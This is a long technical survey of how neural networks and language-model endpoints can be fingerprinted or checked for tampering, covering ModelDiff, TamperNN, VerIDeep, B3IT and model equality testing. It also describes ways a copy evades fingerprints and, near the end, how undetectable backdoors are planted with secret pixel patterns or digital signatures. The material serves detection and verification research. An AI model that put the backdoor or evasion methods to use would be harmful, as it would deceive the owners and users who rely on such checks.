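Suppose three pairs of images give the original network the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). A suspect network with the vector (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) reacts strongly to the same pairs, and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.99. An unrelated network with the vector (0.3, 0.9, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.67 with the original. That still looks high because the vectors contain distances, which are never negative, so the cosine can't be negative either. Two long vectors of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about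 0.75.

Li and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each original. They measure its similarity to several networks that have similar functions but didn't come from it, and use the highest value as the threshold. In their benchmark, a test succeeded if a network and its copy were more similar than any of the 71 comparison pairs. ModelDiff succeeded for 132 of 144 copies, or 91.7%. It failed for all twelve copies that the thief had made by extracting the original into a different architecture.

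A 2025 method measures the boundary more directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Model Lineage Closeness Analysis*, take the sign of the original's gradient at an ordinary image and follow that direction until each network's label changes. These are the crossings from the earlier two-score example. An image counts as a match if the two networks agree on its label both before and after their crossings. If $M_r$ is the share of images that match and $d$ is the average gap between the crossings on those images, the score is

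$$s = (1 - d)\,M_r .$$

For example, if 80 of 100 images match and the average gap is 0.05, the score is 0.76. The suspect only has to return labels, although finding its crossings takes several queries per image.

The two-score example also shows why the choice of images matters. For the inputs (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), the gaps between the crossings are 0.027 and 0.053. Both classifiers change from "positive" to "negative" on each input, so the score is 0.96, even though neither classifier was derived from the other and their boundaries meet at 14.6 degrees. With only two classes, classifiers that give an input the same label before the crossings must also give it the same label after them.

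Tang and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the images in advance. They discard images that fail to match between the original and slightly modified versions of it, since the boundary near them moves too easily. They also discard images that match between the original and independently trained networks, since many networks share the boundary near them. They then choose remaining images that differ greatly from one another. They count a suspect as a copy if it scores above 0.35, a threshold they set using 24 networks outside the main test.

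If a thief has adapted the original network to a new task, the copy's labels don't correspond to the original's. Tang and colleagues then adapt the original to the suspect's task and compare the two adapted networks. This requires the suspect's training data, which the original's owner may not have.

The method was right on 193 of 198 pairs of networks (97%). All five errors were missed copies made by distillation, which here meant training a network of the same architecture to imitate the original's internal activations as well as its outputs. The benchmark did not include extraction into a different architecture, where ModelDiff failed every time, so this result doesn't show that measuring distances can detect such copies.

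### How a copy can lose its fingerprint

Adversarial training is a particular threat to fingerprints made of adversarial examples, because it teaches the copy to label perturbed images correctly instead of repeating the original's mistakes, which the fingerprint records. In Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum's test at an epsilon of 0.025, copies given adversarial training matched only 15% of the fingerprint, less than independent networks did, and were no less accurate than the original on ordinary images.

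For conferrable examples, adversarial training thus makes a copy look independent, whereas for frontier stitching it can make an independent network look marked.

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, compared both fingerprints with their own method on CIFAR-10. They trained copies and independent networks in four architectures and calculated the AUROC for each type of copying.

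| How the thief made the copy | IPGuard | Conferrable examples | SAC-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned all layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pruned the network | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Trained a new network on the original's labels | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Trained a new network on its probabilities | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Trained on its labels, then used adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
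| Adapted the network to new classes | not possible | not possible | 1.00 |

After extraction and adversarial training, IPGuard and conferrable examples did hardly better than guessing. An AUROC from one experiment is a poor guide to another. The figures for ordinary extraction here differ from the 1.0 and 0.63 that Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum reported. Some of the difference may be because the thief and the owner had separate halves of the training data and the copies had several architectures. On a second collection of photographs, both methods did better, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 1.00 for ordinary extraction.

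SAC-m makes test images by pasting a patch of one photograph into another, instead of using adversarial examples. It then calculates how similar a network's outputs are for every pair of test images. The suspect counts as a copy if its table of similarities is close enough to the original's. Because SAC-m compares outputs within each network, it can also be used when the two networks have different classes. It needs no extra networks, so preparing the test images took 4.45 seconds, compared with about seven hours for the conferrable examples.

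Guan and colleagues' method works less well without output probabilities. When they tested it with labels only, it still worked for most kinds of copying, but the AUROC was 0 for copies that had been retrained in every layer for new classes. This means that every such copy looked less like the original than every independent network did. An operator can therefore hide this type of copy by returning only labels.

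A thief can also try to recognise the owner's queries and refuse to answer them, or answer them wrongly. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum trained a classifier to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. At epsilons up to 0.025, its AUROC against their fingerprint was only 0.67, so a thief using it would also have rejected many ordinary customers' queries. Detection became easier as epsilon grew, which is a further disadvantage for frontier stitching because it needs a large epsilon.

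### False accusations of independent networks

Tang and colleagues also counted how often each method wrongly identified a network as a copy. In 126 of their 198 pairs, one network came from the other, and the remaining 72 pairs were unrelated.

| Method | Copies recognised, of 126 | Unrelated pairs accused, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | 85 | 0 |
| Conferrable examples | 98 | 0 |
| ModelDiff | 126 | 51 |
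| SAC | 125 | 65 |
| Tang and colleagues | 121 | 0 |

ModelDiff and SAC flagged nearly every copy, but they also flagged most of the unrelated networks as copies. The thresholds probably explain much of this. Tang and colleagues fitted their own method's threshold to sample networks but used 0.5 for all the older methods. With ModelDiff, even random responses can give a similarity above 0.5, which is why Li and colleagues fit the threshold to each original network. The table is therefore not a fair ranking, but it shows what can happen when these methods are used with a standard threshold.

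It also explains how SAC could have an AUROC of 1.00 in one paper and flag 65 of 72 unrelated pairs as copies in another. A perfect AUROC means that some threshold separates copies from independent networks, but an owner with one suspect still has to find that threshold, which requires independent networks of the same kind as the suspect.

Zero false accusations in 72 pairs is consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%, the upper end of the Wilson interval. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the pairs share networks. A 5% error rate matters if the owner tests many suspects. Suppose 10 of 1,000 online services run a copy, and the test flags all 10 but also flags 5% of the others. About 50 of the 60 flagged services would then be falsely accused.

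Some networks that were not copied from the original are also much more similar to it than others, because developers often adapt the same public network to their own needs. Tang and colleagues measured pairs of networks with such a common ancestor. These pairs scored lower than a network and its direct copy, but clearly higher than unrelated networks. If the owner's network and a rival's both came from the same public one, the test may detect a real relationship that involves no theft. The owner should therefore include other descendants of that public network among the comparison networks.

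Shared training data can have a similar effect. *DeepTaster* (Park, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) uses FGSM to look for networks trained on a stolen dataset. It converts each perturbation into a spectrum, which shows how much of the perturbation is made up of coarse patterns and how much is made up of fine ones. Perturbations from three different architectures trained on the same data had very similar spectra. This helps owners of stolen data, but it also means that two companies using the same public dataset can end up with networks that react similarly to FGSM.

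The owner must also choose the inputs before testing the suspect network. Otherwise, someone could query the suspect on thousands of boundary inputs, keep 100 on which it happens to match, and make any network look copied. The p-value from the coin-flip model would then be meaningless. The owner could guard against this by depositing a dated copy of the inputs and recorded answers with a third party.

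A dated record also helps establish who copied whom. A thief with a stolen copy of a network can compute boundary inputs on it just as the owner can, and the owner's network will match them. The owner therefore needs other evidence, such as training records, to show which network came first.

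## Can boundary inputs show that a deployed model has been changed?

An owner who suspects that someone has altered a deployed network needs inputs whose labels change after any alteration, however small. Le Merrer and Trédan call such an input a marker. Markers differ from the inputs used to find stolen copies, whose labels should stay the same when a thief fine-tunes or prunes the network. The owner records the original network's labels for a secret set of markers, submits the same set to the deployed network from time to time, and treats even one changed label as a sign of alteration.

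An ideal marker would change label under every possible alteration of the model. Le Merrer and Trédan doubt that anyone will find one, so they look for small sets of markers that each have a good chance of changing label. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% reduces the number of markers needed for 99% confidence from 459 to 7, by the query-count formula given earlier.

### Four ways to choose markers

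*TamperNN* compares four kinds of marker:

- **Ordinary images.** The owner draws them at random from the test set.
- **Random grids.** Every pixel is black or white at random. Training constrains the boundary mainly near real images, so Le Merrer and Trédan expected it to move more freely in regions far from them.
- **Images sensitive to weight noise.** The owner adds a small random amount to every weight and keeps the test images whose label changes.
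- **FGSM images near the boundary.** The owner applies FGSM to the test set at a low epsilon and raises it until enough images change label.

Making the random grids requires only the input format, while making the FGSM images requires white-box access to the original network. All four require only labels from the deployed network.

For the FGSM markers, Le Merrer and Trédan used the lowest epsilon that gave at least 200 usable images out of 10,000 test digits. This was 0.04 for a fully connected network, 0.08 for a convolutional one and 0.14 for a recurrent one. At such a low epsilon, only images that start near the boundary cross it, and they can end up no further than epsilon past it.

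Each set had 100 markers, and the team repeated every test ten times. They altered the three networks by quantizing them to 8 bits, setting small weights to zero, fine-tuning them on 300 digits, and embedding the frontier-stitching watermark. Quantization changed accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points and the other alterations changed it by at most 1.3, so an accuracy check would have given little evidence of the changes.

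| Marker | Highest reported share of changed labels | Alteration and network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | below 2% | all four alterations, all three networks |
| Images sensitive to weight noise | about 50% | fine-tuning, fully connected |
| FGSM images | 86% | watermark, recurrent |

The FGSM markers did best on average, followed by the random grids. Setting the recurrent network's small weights to zero changed the labels of 79.1% of the FGSM markers, so three markers would be enough to detect this change with 99% confidence if their labels changed independently. The weight-noise images had their best results on the fully connected network and were the worst of the three new methods on the recurrent one. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that the recurrent network is more robust to direct changes in its weights.

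The 86% is probably a favourable case, because frontier stitching corrects a network's mistakes on FGSM images and the FGSM markers record mistakes of that kind. But none of the ordinary images changed label on the same network, so the watermark would have gone unnoticed without specially chosen inputs.

The fifth alteration was a trojan in a different digit network, with two variants. The variants changed the labels of 5.2% and 5.3% of ordinary images, and of 45.6% and 45.0% of random grids. Ten random grids would detect the first variant 99.8% of the time, compared with 42% for ten ordinary images. Random grids look like static, though, so an attacker who inspected the queries could easily recognise them.

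The evidence for FGSM markers comes from four alterations to three small digit classifiers. Le Merrer and Trédan did not test these markers on the trojaned network.

### Very small alterations and larger networks

To find the limits of detection, Le Merrer and Trédan set more and more of the fully connected network's weights to zero. Zeroing all weights smaller than 0.004 changed accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, or two digits out of 10,000, and neither the ordinary images nor the weight-noise images revealed the change. At a threshold of 0.003, accuracy did not change. They treat the original and altered networks as indistinguishable on the test set at that threshold, although equal accuracy doesn't rule out a few changed labels.

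For slightly larger alterations, between 0.01% and 0.5% of ordinary images changed label, compared with 1% to 10% of the weight-noise images. At the low end of these ranges, detecting an alteration with 99% confidence takes 459 weight-noise images or about 46,000 ordinary ones, which is more than the test set contains.

The team also tested five large public image classifiers: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121. They set small weights to zero and queried the networks with face photographs from VGGFace2. The published parameter counts match those of the standard versions trained on ImageNet, so the networks had probably not learned to recognise faces, and many of the photographs may have had narrow margins from the start.

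This test compared only ordinary and weight-noise images. Neither type detected the weakest alteration, and only the weight-noise images detected the next weakest. At higher thresholds both types detected the alteration, but the weight-noise images changed label more often, up to 15 times as often on VGG19. The results support choosing markers carefully on large networks, but they don't show whether FGSM is a good way to choose them.

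### Are false alarms impossible?

*TamperNN*'s claim that a deterministic model causes no false alarms holds only while the hardware stays the same, as the earlier experiment with four processor families showed. It also depends on what counts as tampering. Le Merrer and Trédan describe an attack as any action on the model's weights by someone other than its creator or operator. Their formal definition, however, depends only on labels, so a model stops being "stable" as soon as any label changes. If a new processor changes a label, the resulting alarm is correct under the formal definition but false under the description.

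A small amount of randomness is enough to cause false alarms. Suppose that each of 100 markers has a 0.1% chance of receiving a different label at any check, even though the weights are unchanged. If the label changes are independent, at least one occurs in 9.5% of checks, or about three times a month with daily checks.

The owner could raise an alarm only after three mismatches, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 0.015% per check. The check would still catch an alteration that changes half the markers, but its chance of detecting one that changes only 2% of them would fall from 87% to 32%. Requiring more mismatches also does little to prevent false alarms caused by a new processor, which can change many markers at once.

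The owner could instead record the reference labels on the deployed device, right after installation. This keeps differences between the owner's computer and the device from affecting the comparison, but the labels would reflect any tampering that had already happened.

### Maximising sensitivity to the weights

FGSM uses the gradient with respect to the input. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, instead search for Sensitive-Samples, inputs at which the outputs are most sensitive to the weights. The method is meant for customers who upload a network to a cloud service and can then only query it. Asking the service for a hash (a short code computed from the file) would not show whether the network had been changed, because a dishonest operator could return the original's hash while running a different network.

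If someone changes the weights $W$ by a small amount $\Delta w$, the outputs change by approximately their slopes with respect to the weights times $\Delta w$. The customer doesn't know $\Delta w$ in advance, so the method looks for an input $v$ that makes the slopes large overall:

$$v = \arg\max_x \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2 .$$

The expression on the right is the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every weight. He et al. present the change in the outputs as proportional to this sum. That is true on average if the weights change independently at random by similar amounts, but in a particular alteration, the effects of the weight changes may cancel out.

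In a two-class classifier that turns a linear score $w^\top x$ into a probability $p$, the slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)w_i$ with respect to pixel $x_i$ and $p(1-p)x_i$ with respect to weight $w_i$. FGSM therefore takes its direction from the weights, while the sensitivity of a Sensitive-Sample comes partly from its pixels. Both slopes contain the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 on the decision boundary and 0.0099 where the network is 99% confident. A search for inputs that are sensitive to the weights thus tends to move towards the boundary, even though its objective has no term for the boundary.

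The search starts from an ordinary image and takes small steps that increase the sum of squared slopes. It keeps every pixel in the valid range and stops if the image differs too much from the original, so that an operator cannot easily tell a test query from normal use.

A single image may miss some changes to the network. If a neuron outputs zero because its input is negative, changing its outgoing weights has no effect on the network's output for that image. He and colleagues therefore generate many candidate images and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. At each step, they add the candidate that activates the most neurons not activated by the images already chosen.

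The method was tested on a trojaned face recognition network, traffic sign classifiers altered to misread stop signs, a compressed CIFAR-10 network, and a one-layer face classifier with arbitrary changes to its weights. When the service returned only a label, fewer than ten samples were enough to detect more than 99.5% of the alterations. When it returned probabilities or several top labels, fewer than three were enough.

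These rates look better than those of the FGSM markers, but the experiments used different networks and often larger alterations. For example, compression lowered the network's accuracy from 87.6% to 84.1%, while no digit network in *TamperNN*'s main test lost more than 1.3 points. He and colleagues computed the slopes only for the last layer's weights, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer. Their samples may be less sensitive to alterations confined to earlier layers.

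### From pixels to prompts

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models use a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. FGSM can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't adjust a token in the same way because tokens are discrete.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a tester with white-box access could compute a gradient for those numbers. After an FGSM step, however, the list would almost never match a real token, so the tester couldn't send it to a service that accepts only text. Some methods use gradients to choose which tokens to replace, but they still need the model's weights.

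The idea of a boundary input applies more easily to language models. A language model gives a logit to every token that could come next, so each token acts as a class. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, the prompt lies on a decision boundary. Chauvin and colleagues call such prompts Border Inputs and prove that they are particularly good at revealing small changes to the model.

### What a tie does at low temperature

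Language models usually choose the next token at random according to its probability. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the choice is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A low temperature magnifies the differences between logits, so the model chooses the leading token more often.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, have a non-negligible probability, and a small change to the weights raises A's logit by 0.01 relative to B's. The table shows the probability of A before and after the change, first for a prompt where the two tokens were tied and then for one where A already led by 0.1.

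| Temperature | Tie: before | Tie: after | Lead of 0.1: before | Lead of 0.1: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% | 99.998% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.001, the original model answers the tied prompt with the two tokens equally often, while the changed model answers it with A almost every time. Both models answer the other prompt with A, so its output can't be used to detect the change.

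Chauvin and colleagues' theorem makes this precise for very small changes. Let the weights move a distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $h$, and let $s$ be the rate at which this movement changes the gap between the two logits. With two tokens, their measure of detectability, a squared signal-to-noise ratio, is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{p(1-p)\,s^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $p$ is the probability of A. The general version allows any number of tokens. As the temperature falls towards zero, there are two cases:

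- If one token has the highest logit, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $\tau^2$, and detectability falls to zero.
- If two or more tokens tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 in the two-token case, and detectability grows without limit for almost every direction $h$.

The exceptions are directions that change all the tied logits at the same rate, so that $s$ is zero and the tie remains. A direction drawn at random has probability zero of being one of them. Fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, but it is unlikely to preserve a tie exactly.

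Detectability determines how many queries the tester needs. For the best possible test with $n$ queries, the chance of missing the change is approximately

$$P(\text{miss}) \approx \Phi\left(Q_\alpha - \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{SNR}(h)\right),$$

where $Q_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a false alarm rate of 5%. For the tied prompt in the table, keeping both error rates at 5% takes about 433,000 queries at a temperature of 1, about 4,330 at 0.1 and only 43 at 0.01.

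Exact ties should almost never happen if logits can be any real number, but Chauvin and colleagues found many prompts that behave as if tied. They give two reasons. Computers store logits with limited precision, so rounding can make two nearly equal logits identical. The servers are also not deterministic, so the logits vary slightly from one run to the next.

Nondeterminism on the server probably matters a great deal at a temperature of exactly zero, because software then normally takes the token with the highest logit, and a fully deterministic server would break a tie the same way every time. *TamperNN* needs identical queries to get identical answers, whereas a prompt counts as a Border Input only if repeating it produces different answers.

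### How B3IT finds and uses these prompts

Chauvin and colleagues turned the theorem into a method called B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. It uses no gradients, weights or probabilities:

1. Collect many very short prompts, ideally one token each.
2. Send each prompt three times at the lowest temperature the service allows.
3. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token.
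4. Sample five of them 50 times each, as a reference.
5. Later, sample each of the five three times and compare the results with the reference.

Using three tries in step 2 is a compromise. A prompt with two equally likely tokens produces both in three tries 75% of the time, compared with 50% in two tries and 87.5% in four. If 1% of prompts are Border Inputs, finding one takes an average of about 400 queries with two tries, 399 with three and 456 with four. Four tries take fewer queries on average than three only if more than 75% of prompts are Border Inputs.

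The theory suggests that step 5 should report a change if any token appears in only one of the two sets of samples. With only three new samples per prompt, this rule would often cause false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will be the same token 25% of the time. With five prompts, this would happen for at least one prompt in 76% of checks, even if the model had not changed.

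In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies, and averaged it over the prompts. If the reference is half A and half B, three new samples of A give a distance of 0.5, and two of A and one of B give 0.17. The expected distance is 0.25 for a prompt whose output probabilities have not changed and 0.5 for one that now always produces A or always produces B. If none of the five prompts has changed in this way, their average distance would reach 0.5 in only about one check in a thousand.

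### Accuracy on known changes

To measure accuracy, the team used TinyChange, a benchmark of language models deliberately altered by varying amounts. It covered nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The alterations included fine-tuning, removing some weights and adding random noise to the weights. The search tried 20,000 prompts per model and found 105 to 1,182 Border Inputs for each, or 0.5% to 5.9% of the prompts.

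B3IT distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an average AUROC of 0.90 across all models and alterations. When the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning on one example, the AUROC was 0.87. Checking once an hour would cost $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Model equality testing, described below, was the closest competitor that also uses only output text. It had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost as B3IT and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, which is the basis for the claim that B3IT costs one thirtieth as much. That ratio applies to repeated monitoring on this benchmark, which some of the same researchers had created for an earlier method. Chauvin and colleagues tried to be fair to model equality testing by testing many settings, including a temperature of zero.

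### Tests on public services

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for Border Inputs on 131 endpoints, each a model offered by a particular provider, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one Border Input on 95 endpoints (73%) using up to 1,000 prompts, and on 99 (76%) using up to 2,000. Including models that must produce some reasoning text before they answer brought the total to 102 (78%). They found at least five Border Inputs, the number B3IT normally uses, on 91 endpoints.

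The sample consisted of inexpensive endpoints, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the share could differ for the largest models. Two endpoints hid their reasoning, so the tester couldn't see the first token the model produced.

The team found Border Inputs on a lower share of an earlier set of endpoints, 53 of 93 (57%), even though they tried up to 5,000 prompts on each. They then checked these 53 once a day for 23 days. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

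A change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer one. Two other cases may be related to a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. Nobody outside the providers knows what happened on the other endpoints, so the experiment shows that B3IT can detect a real replacement, but not how often it raises false alarms or misses changes.

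The four-day condition also excludes short incidents. A change that affects only some requests can be hard to detect as well. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If those requests always produced A at a tied prompt, the overall probability of A would rise from 50% to 58%. Three samples from each of five prompts would rarely reveal this.

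### Comparing whole answers

B3IT compares a service with its own past, so it can't show that the service was originally running the promised model. The method in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) can check this if the tester has samples from a trusted copy of that model. It tests whether the service's answers and the copy's answers to the same prompts could come from the same distribution. The tester doesn't need access to the service's weights or probabilities, and can use prompts from their own work.

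The test counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token. "The cat sat down" and "the dog sat there" match in two positions out of four if each word is one token. Write $k(y, y')$ for this count, suitably scaled. For answers from the trusted copy $P$ and the service $Q$, the statistic estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[k(P, P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Q, Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P, Q)],$$

which compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between them. If the average is 20 matches within each group but only 17 between them, the result is 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. If the distributions are the same, it is zero apart from sampling error. To decide whether a value is surprisingly large, a program can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

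With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% across quantization and watermarking of the generated text, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. One test of the most expensive endpoint cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. One provider's version of the smallest model differed from the released weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

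A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI was one of only two providers that had disclosed optimisations that could alter the output (in its case, quantization), yet it passed every test. The paper declares that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same method to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It also warns that a pass does not prove faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

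### When a service returns log-probabilities

Some services return each token's log-probability along with the text. Log-probability tracking uses these values to monitor a model, and on TinyChange it needed only one prompt with ten samples. It works even when the top tokens aren't tied. In the table above, the prompt where A led by 0.1 showed almost no visible change at a temperature of 1, but A's log-probability rose from −0.644 to −0.640. A tester who saw only tokens would need a huge number of samples to detect that difference.

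| Method | What the service must return | Result on TinyChange |
|---|---|---|
| B3IT | the first token | AUROC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year |
| Model equality testing | longer answers | AUROC of 0.61 at $2.20 a year, 0.88 at $67 |
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | slightly more accurate than B3IT, at comparable cost |

According to Chauvin and colleagues, only a fraction of public endpoints return log-probabilities. When an endpoint does, tracking the log-probabilities is simpler because the tester doesn't have to find Border Inputs.

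### Changes in hardware and software

All these methods can give a different result when the hardware or software changes but the weights don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different processor or software version may add the same numbers in a different order.

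A server can also change the order from one minute to the next. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Thinking Machines Lab that traced much of the variation between runs to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. This number depends on how busy the server is. A tied prompt might therefore favour one token in the daytime and another at night, and a tester who collected the reference samples at night could mistake heavier daytime traffic for a new model. Chauvin and colleagues mixed simulated traffic into their benchmark for this reason. A tester can also collect the reference samples over several days.

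Border Inputs seem to depend on more than the model's name. The odds that a prompt was a Border Input on one endpoint were 2.40 times as high if it was also one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, and 1.07 times as high if it was one on an endpoint for a different model. If the published weights alone determined which prompts were Border Inputs, providers of the same model should agree much more closely. Differences in hardware, software and numerical precision probably explain much of the disagreement, though the search also misses some Border Inputs by chance.

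Whether such a change counts as a false alarm depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that accuses an operator of altering its weights needs to rule out a new processor as the cause, but a customer whose software relies on consistent answers may want to know about the processor too. The faults at Anthropic were in the infrastructure, and in three incidents in 2025 the chatbot Grok received modified system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's text. An alarm would have been useful in any of these cases, even if the weights never changed.

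A tester can design the test to ignore certain changes. Gao and colleagues accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a Llama model, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. Similarly, the owner of an image classifier could run the markers on every approved processor and software version, and discard any whose label varies. But the discarded markers are likely to be the ones closest to the boundary, so the remaining set will miss some of the smallest changes to the weights.

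## What can agreement or disagreement on these inputs prove?

A single input on which two networks disagree proves that they differ. Showing that the difference matters also takes evidence about how people will use the networks. No practical number of test inputs can prove that the networks are equivalent, even if they agree on every one.

### Showing that two networks differ

If two deterministic networks consistently give the same input different labels, they compute different functions. This is true however the tester found the input, even if the FGSM step followed a misleading gradient. The tester should keep the exact file and repeat the query on the same hardware, because rounding alone can change a label near the boundary. If a service's answers vary from one request to the next, the tester needs a statistical comparison instead.

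A changed label on a deployed model could come from a trojan, a routine conversion to 8 bits or a new processor, so the disagreement doesn't reveal its cause.

### Showing that the difference matters

The disagreement rate on FGSM inputs is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the tester chose those inputs for being close to a boundary. In the five-degree example, the rate was 45% on FGSM inputs and 2.8% in ordinary use.

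A tester can estimate the disagreement rate in use directly by running both networks on a random sample of real inputs. The tester can also calculate how much low-margin inputs contribute to that rate. If 2% of real inputs have small margins and the networks disagree on 30% of those, these inputs contribute 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. The 30% must be measured on real inputs with small margins, like the photographs Rane selected, because FGSM images with the same margins may behave differently.

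A disagreement also matters more if one of the labels is clearly wrong. If an image looks equally like a shirt and a coat, neither label is a serious mistake. Aghababaeyan and colleagues warn that invalid test images can distort an assessment of two models, and that people often have to check the images by hand. A rare disagreement about which way an aircraft should turn may be more important than a common one about clothing, because the consequences are more serious.

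The rarity of FGSM images is less reassuring if someone may attack the network, because an attacker can submit them on purpose even if no camera would ever produce them. The tester then has to consider whether a real attacker would have enough access to compute such images and could make changes of that size unnoticed.

### What agreement leaves open

The earlier query-count formula also gives a limit on the share $p$ of some population of inputs on which two networks disagree. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which the chance that $n$ independent probes all produce agreement falls to 5%:

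$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no disagreement in 300 probes, the bound is 0.99%. The Wilson interval gives a limit of 1.3% because it is two-sided. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It advises against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong in a limited number of operations.

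With a 1% bound on disagreements, a service that answers a million requests a day could still give 10,000 of them a different label. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million probes, all with matching labels. The probes also have to be independent, so images made from one photograph at several epsilons count as roughly one probe.

The bound applies only to the population that the probes came from. If the tester made 300 FGSM images from daytime road photographs, the bound limits the disagreement rate on FGSM images made in the same way from similar photographs. It doesn't limit the rate on photographs taken at night, or even on the original photographs.

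Extending the bound to other inputs requires an assumption about how the boundaries can differ. In the plane example, both boundaries are straight lines through the origin. If 300 probes at a distance of 0.01 from one boundary produced no disagreement, the angle between the boundaries would be at most about 0.25 degrees. The classifiers would then disagree on at most 0.14% of ordinary inputs, which is one seventh of the limit that 300 ordinary probes would give. But a real network's boundary can move in one place and stay fixed everywhere else, and someone who secretly alters a network will try to move the boundary only where nobody will test it.

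### A change that testing can't find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change a network's answers. Suppose an attacker copies classifier A and adds a check on 128 chosen pixels. If the last bits of those pixels' brightness values match a secret pattern, the copy returns the attacker's label. Otherwise it returns A's label. If the last bits of a test image are effectively random, they match the pattern with probability $2^{-128}$, about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so the two classifiers will agree on every boundary input a tester is likely to try.

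The attacker can set the pattern in any image by changing pixels by at most 1/255, the smallest epsilon that an 8-bit image can record. Almost every image therefore has a neighbour within that epsilon on which the classifiers disagree. FGSM can't find this neighbour because the check for the pattern either succeeds or fails. Matching a few more bits doesn't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to change the pixels.

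Anyone who can read the copy's program can find this backdoor's pattern. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) avoid this weakness in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* by using digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key and a public key. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't feasibly forge one.

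The construction treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The network runs the signature check alongside the original classifier, and if the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. The network contains only the public key, so reading its weights doesn't help anyone produce a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company could then sell applicants a small adjustment to their details that guarantees approval, such as a change to the last digits of the requested amount.

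Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for algorithms that can only query the classifier, while white-box undetectability means that it holds even for algorithms that receive all the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, an attacker can give any classifier a signature backdoor that is black-box undetectable. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

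Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test based only on outputs has a negligible chance of finding even one disagreement between the original network and the backdoored version, however its inputs are chosen. White-box access doesn't help find one either, so FGSM, PGD and joint searches such as DeepXplore would also fail. A person who inspects the weights might still notice the signature check, which the researchers don't try to hide.

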